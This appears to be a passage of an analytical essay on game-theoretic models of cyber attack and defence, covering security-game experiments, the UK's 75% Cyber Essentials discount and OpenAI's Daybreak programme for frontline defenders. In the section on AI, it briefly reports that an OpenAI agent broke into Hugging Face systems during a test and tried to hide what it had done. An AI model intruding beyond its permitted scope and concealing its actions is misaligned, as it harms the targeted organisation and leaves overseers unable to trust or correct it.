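Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher sets the payoffs. In *BASCPS* (2020), 145 students at Purdue University acted as network defenders. They played ten rounds on each network. In each round, every student divided 24 units of defence among the possible attack routes and then learned whether the attack had succeeded. Their choices varied widely, but on average they put more into the most important route as the rounds went on. They also tended to spread their defences across several routes, and this tendency weakened only slightly.

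These students learned from their own results, not from seeing how well others had done, so the experiment cannot show whether defenders copy one another.

*Bounded Reasoning* (2026) describes a more recent experiment in which 80 people recruited online each defended a network for 40 rounds. In each round, the player chose one of six vulnerable points to protect and the attacker chose one to attack. In one version, players saw only the network, the payoffs, both sides' choices and their own reward. The experiment draws on cognitive hierarchy theory, which holds that people differ in how many steps ahead they reason about an opponent. Unlike a pure imitator, a defender who reasons this way could adopt a strategy before anyone else has succeeded with it.

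*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) describes a 2009 study by James Pita and colleagues in which people played the attackers and could observe the defender's strategy only to a limited extent. The most successful defence assumed that anchoring bias would lead attackers to misjudge its probabilities. An equilibrium strategy that assumes perfectly rational attackers may therefore not be the best against people.

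The survey *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (2021) covers experiments with decoys. In one, 130 professional security testers tried to break into a network, and those who knew it might contain decoys took much longer to act. In another, attackers hit decoys more often than real machines. Both results suggest that a defence can make attacking take more effort without stopping a larger share of attacks on real machines. Such experiments could also measure this added effort by recording how many extra hours the attackers spend.

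Bashir and colleagues cite experiments on bargaining and generosity as evidence that finite-population models predict human behaviour closely. These experiments support the general method more than its use for cyber attacks. The two subsidy experiments described earlier are closer to the subject.

A direct test would need groups of attackers and defenders who play each other repeatedly. In some sessions, players would see what another member of their own group chose and earned. In others, they would see only their own results. If players who saw someone earning 1 more than they did copied that person 60% of the time, β would be ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 per unit of payoff.

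The experimenter could use the payoffs of the cyclic game and introduce a fine for attackers halfway through. With the numbers from the earlier example, a fine of 0.2 should halve the average share of defenders and leave the share of attackers unchanged. Most people would expect the fine to reduce attacks, so this result would be much better evidence for the model than another expected trend.

### The UK discount on certification

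A subsidy programme can also test the models if someone collects the right data. On 3 November 2026, the UK government announced a 75% discount on Cyber Essentials for micro, small and medium-sized businesses. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026) gives the discounted price as £80 to £125 plus tax. According to EconoTimes' *UK Offers Eligible Smaller Businesses 75% Off Cyber Essentials* (2026), the discount applies only to a firm's first certification.

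These firms are ordinary defenders deciding whether to buy protection, not the committed defenders of the models, and the government pays part of the price directly. Since Cyber Essentials covers basic protections, their decision is also closer to the basic game's choice between defence and no defence than to a choice between strong and weak defence.

The programme is too small to test deterrence, since criminals would hardly notice it even if every participating firm joined because of the discount. Chapman (2026), in *UK SMEs offered 75% discount on Cyber Essentials certification*, puts the fund at £2.4 million. Each discount is worth about £240 to £375, so the money would cover between 6,400 and 10,000 firms, less than 1% of the 1.4 million in the 2025 survey's population.

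The programme could still show whether price is what stops firms from certifying. Muncaster reports 46,245 basic certificates in the year to June 2026, nearly three-quarters of them renewals, which leaves about 12,000 first certifications. Roughly 11,000 of these probably went to small and medium-sized organisations, since large ones received only about a tenth of certificates in 2024–25, according to the UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber Essentials brochure*. Firms that would have certified anyway could therefore use up the whole fund.

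For the same reason, the number of discounts claimed would be a poor measure of success. A better one is how far first certifications rise above their previous trend. Total certifications were already growing by about 20% a year before the discount, so growth alone would not show that it worked.

If the fund runs out, researchers could compare firms that applied just before it did with firms that applied just after. If 2% of uncertified firms have a serious breach each year, a study would need about 500 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 92% reduction, and about 8,400 in each group for a 28% reduction. The larger figure is close to the number of firms the fund can support. The comparison would work best if the firms that missed the discount stayed uncertified.

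Researchers could test copying by checking whether other firms in the same trade or town later certify at full price. They could also measure how many subsidised firms renew. A firm that has to pay full price the following year will probably renew only if it thinks the certificate is worth it, so a high renewal rate would suggest that temporary subsidies can have lasting effects.

Knowing why firms renew their certification would also help to choose between the published game and the cyclic one. The *Cyber Essentials scheme* page offers free cyber insurance to certified businesses with turnover under £20 million, and certification can help a firm win government contracts. An uncertified firm misses both benefits even in a year without attacks, as the published game assumes. Muncaster reports government figures in which no organisation sought certification because a customer asked for it,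 which would suggest that the benefit from contracts is small. That figure is hard to believe, given that certification can help firms win contracts.

A separate part of the programme offers free certification to suppliers that larger companies nominate, and gives some of them an adviser. EconoTimes reports a grant of up to £7 million for this, nearly three times the discount fund. The offer fits the earlier case for subsidising suppliers. But the nominating companies have pledged to require Cyber Essentials throughout their supply chains, so an increase in certification could come from the requirement, the subsidy or both. Comparing nominated suppliers with others that face the same requirement but pay for their own certification would help to separate the two effects.

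### OpenAI's support for essential services

With *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI committed $1 billion on 3 September 2026 to help organisations that protect essential services. Fadilpašić (2026) describes the commitment as AI credits in *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*, but it also covers training, technical support and partnerships. Daybreak gives approved defenders access to OpenAI's models for tasks such as finding and repairing software flaws.

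OpenAI's programme starts with US water utilities, electric grid operators, state and local governments, community banks and non-profits (The Straits Times, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, 2026). A pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which helps thousands of US public bodies with security, will combine access with guided training (Coker, *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools*, 2026).

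OpenAI chose many of the recipients partly because they lack the budgets, tools and specialists of large companies. They resemble committed defenders because they run essential or public services, but many would probably not have strong defence without help. The support may therefore allow them to commit to it.

OpenAI decides who gets access to Daybreak, so a small shop cannot copy a water utility that does well with it. The shop may still benefit from repairs to software that both use. To test for such effects, OpenAI could publish how many flaws its recipients find, how many of those flaws manufacturers repair, and how long the repairs take.

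The billion dollars doesn't measure adoption. If OpenAI values the access at its normal prices, the access may be worth much less to an organisation that would never have paid them. An organisation may also accept free access and then hardly use it for lack of staff, which is a good reason to include training. Better measures would be how many organisations use the tools every month and how many continue once they have to pay.

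Two later offers reach different kinds of defender. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, from 10 September, gives US federal, state, local and tribal governments half-price usage and free licences, which normally cost $15 per user per month. Much of this usage is ordinary office work, so the number of licences would be a poor measure of strong defence.

On 23 September, OpenAI also offered Daybreak to the Ukrainian government, whose incident response team handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025. Ukraine would defend itself with or without OpenAI, so its experience could show how much the tools help a defender that is already highly committed. That experience would be a poor test of deterrence, because an attacker at war may continue even when attacks lose money.

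### How AI may change the parameters

AI could lower the cost of attacking by writing convincing phishing emails and searching for flaws automatically. It could also make existing defences less effective if attackers found new ways around them. OpenAI predicted in September 2026 that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated within months. According to The Straits Times, one of OpenAI's AI agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July and tried to hide what it had done. AI agents can therefore already carry out real intrusions, but the incident gives no estimate of what a similar attack would cost a criminal, which is the number needed for the models.

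People who expect defenders to gain point to advantages that attackers lack. A software company has its own source code and can repair a flaw for all its customers at once. AI companies can also give trusted defenders more capable tools than they offer the public. Coker reports that Daybreak can review old code, identify the most serious flaws, and develop and test repairs. The UK government is spending £60 million on a national Cyber Shield that uses AI agents, and £70 million on a centre to track vulnerabilities across the economy.

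Both sides could be right about different periods. In an August 2026 letter, more than 100 technology and security companies, including OpenAI, warned of a "narrowing window" in which to strengthen defences before AI-enabled attacks put critical services at severe risk. On this view, defenders have an advantage now but will lose it if they are slow to use AI security tools. Small firms are probably the slowest, since many have nobody whose job is to install security fixes. Some of the signatories sell AI security tools, so they have a commercial reason to stress the danger and the remedy.

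In the baseline with strong and weak defenders, attacking strong defenders would become profitable if AI cut the cost of attacking them by about 60%, or if it reduced the share of attacks that strong defence stops from 82% to below 55%. The July 2026 model by Bashir and colleagues represents AI as a change in how effective attack and defence are, so it could fail to capture a change that mainly makes attacks cheaper.

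Tests of AI hacking ability often use targets that nobody is defending. They can measure what an AI system is capable of, but not how much p falls when the defender also has AI. A more useful evaluation would have skilled teams attack the same network under four conditions: with AI on neither side, only for the attackers, only for the defenders, and on both sides. Recording the success rate, hours worked and computing cost under each condition would give separate estimates of p, c_a and c_d. Repeating the test on a typical small firm's network, defended by its usual staff, would show whether the tools help weak defenders as much as strong ones.
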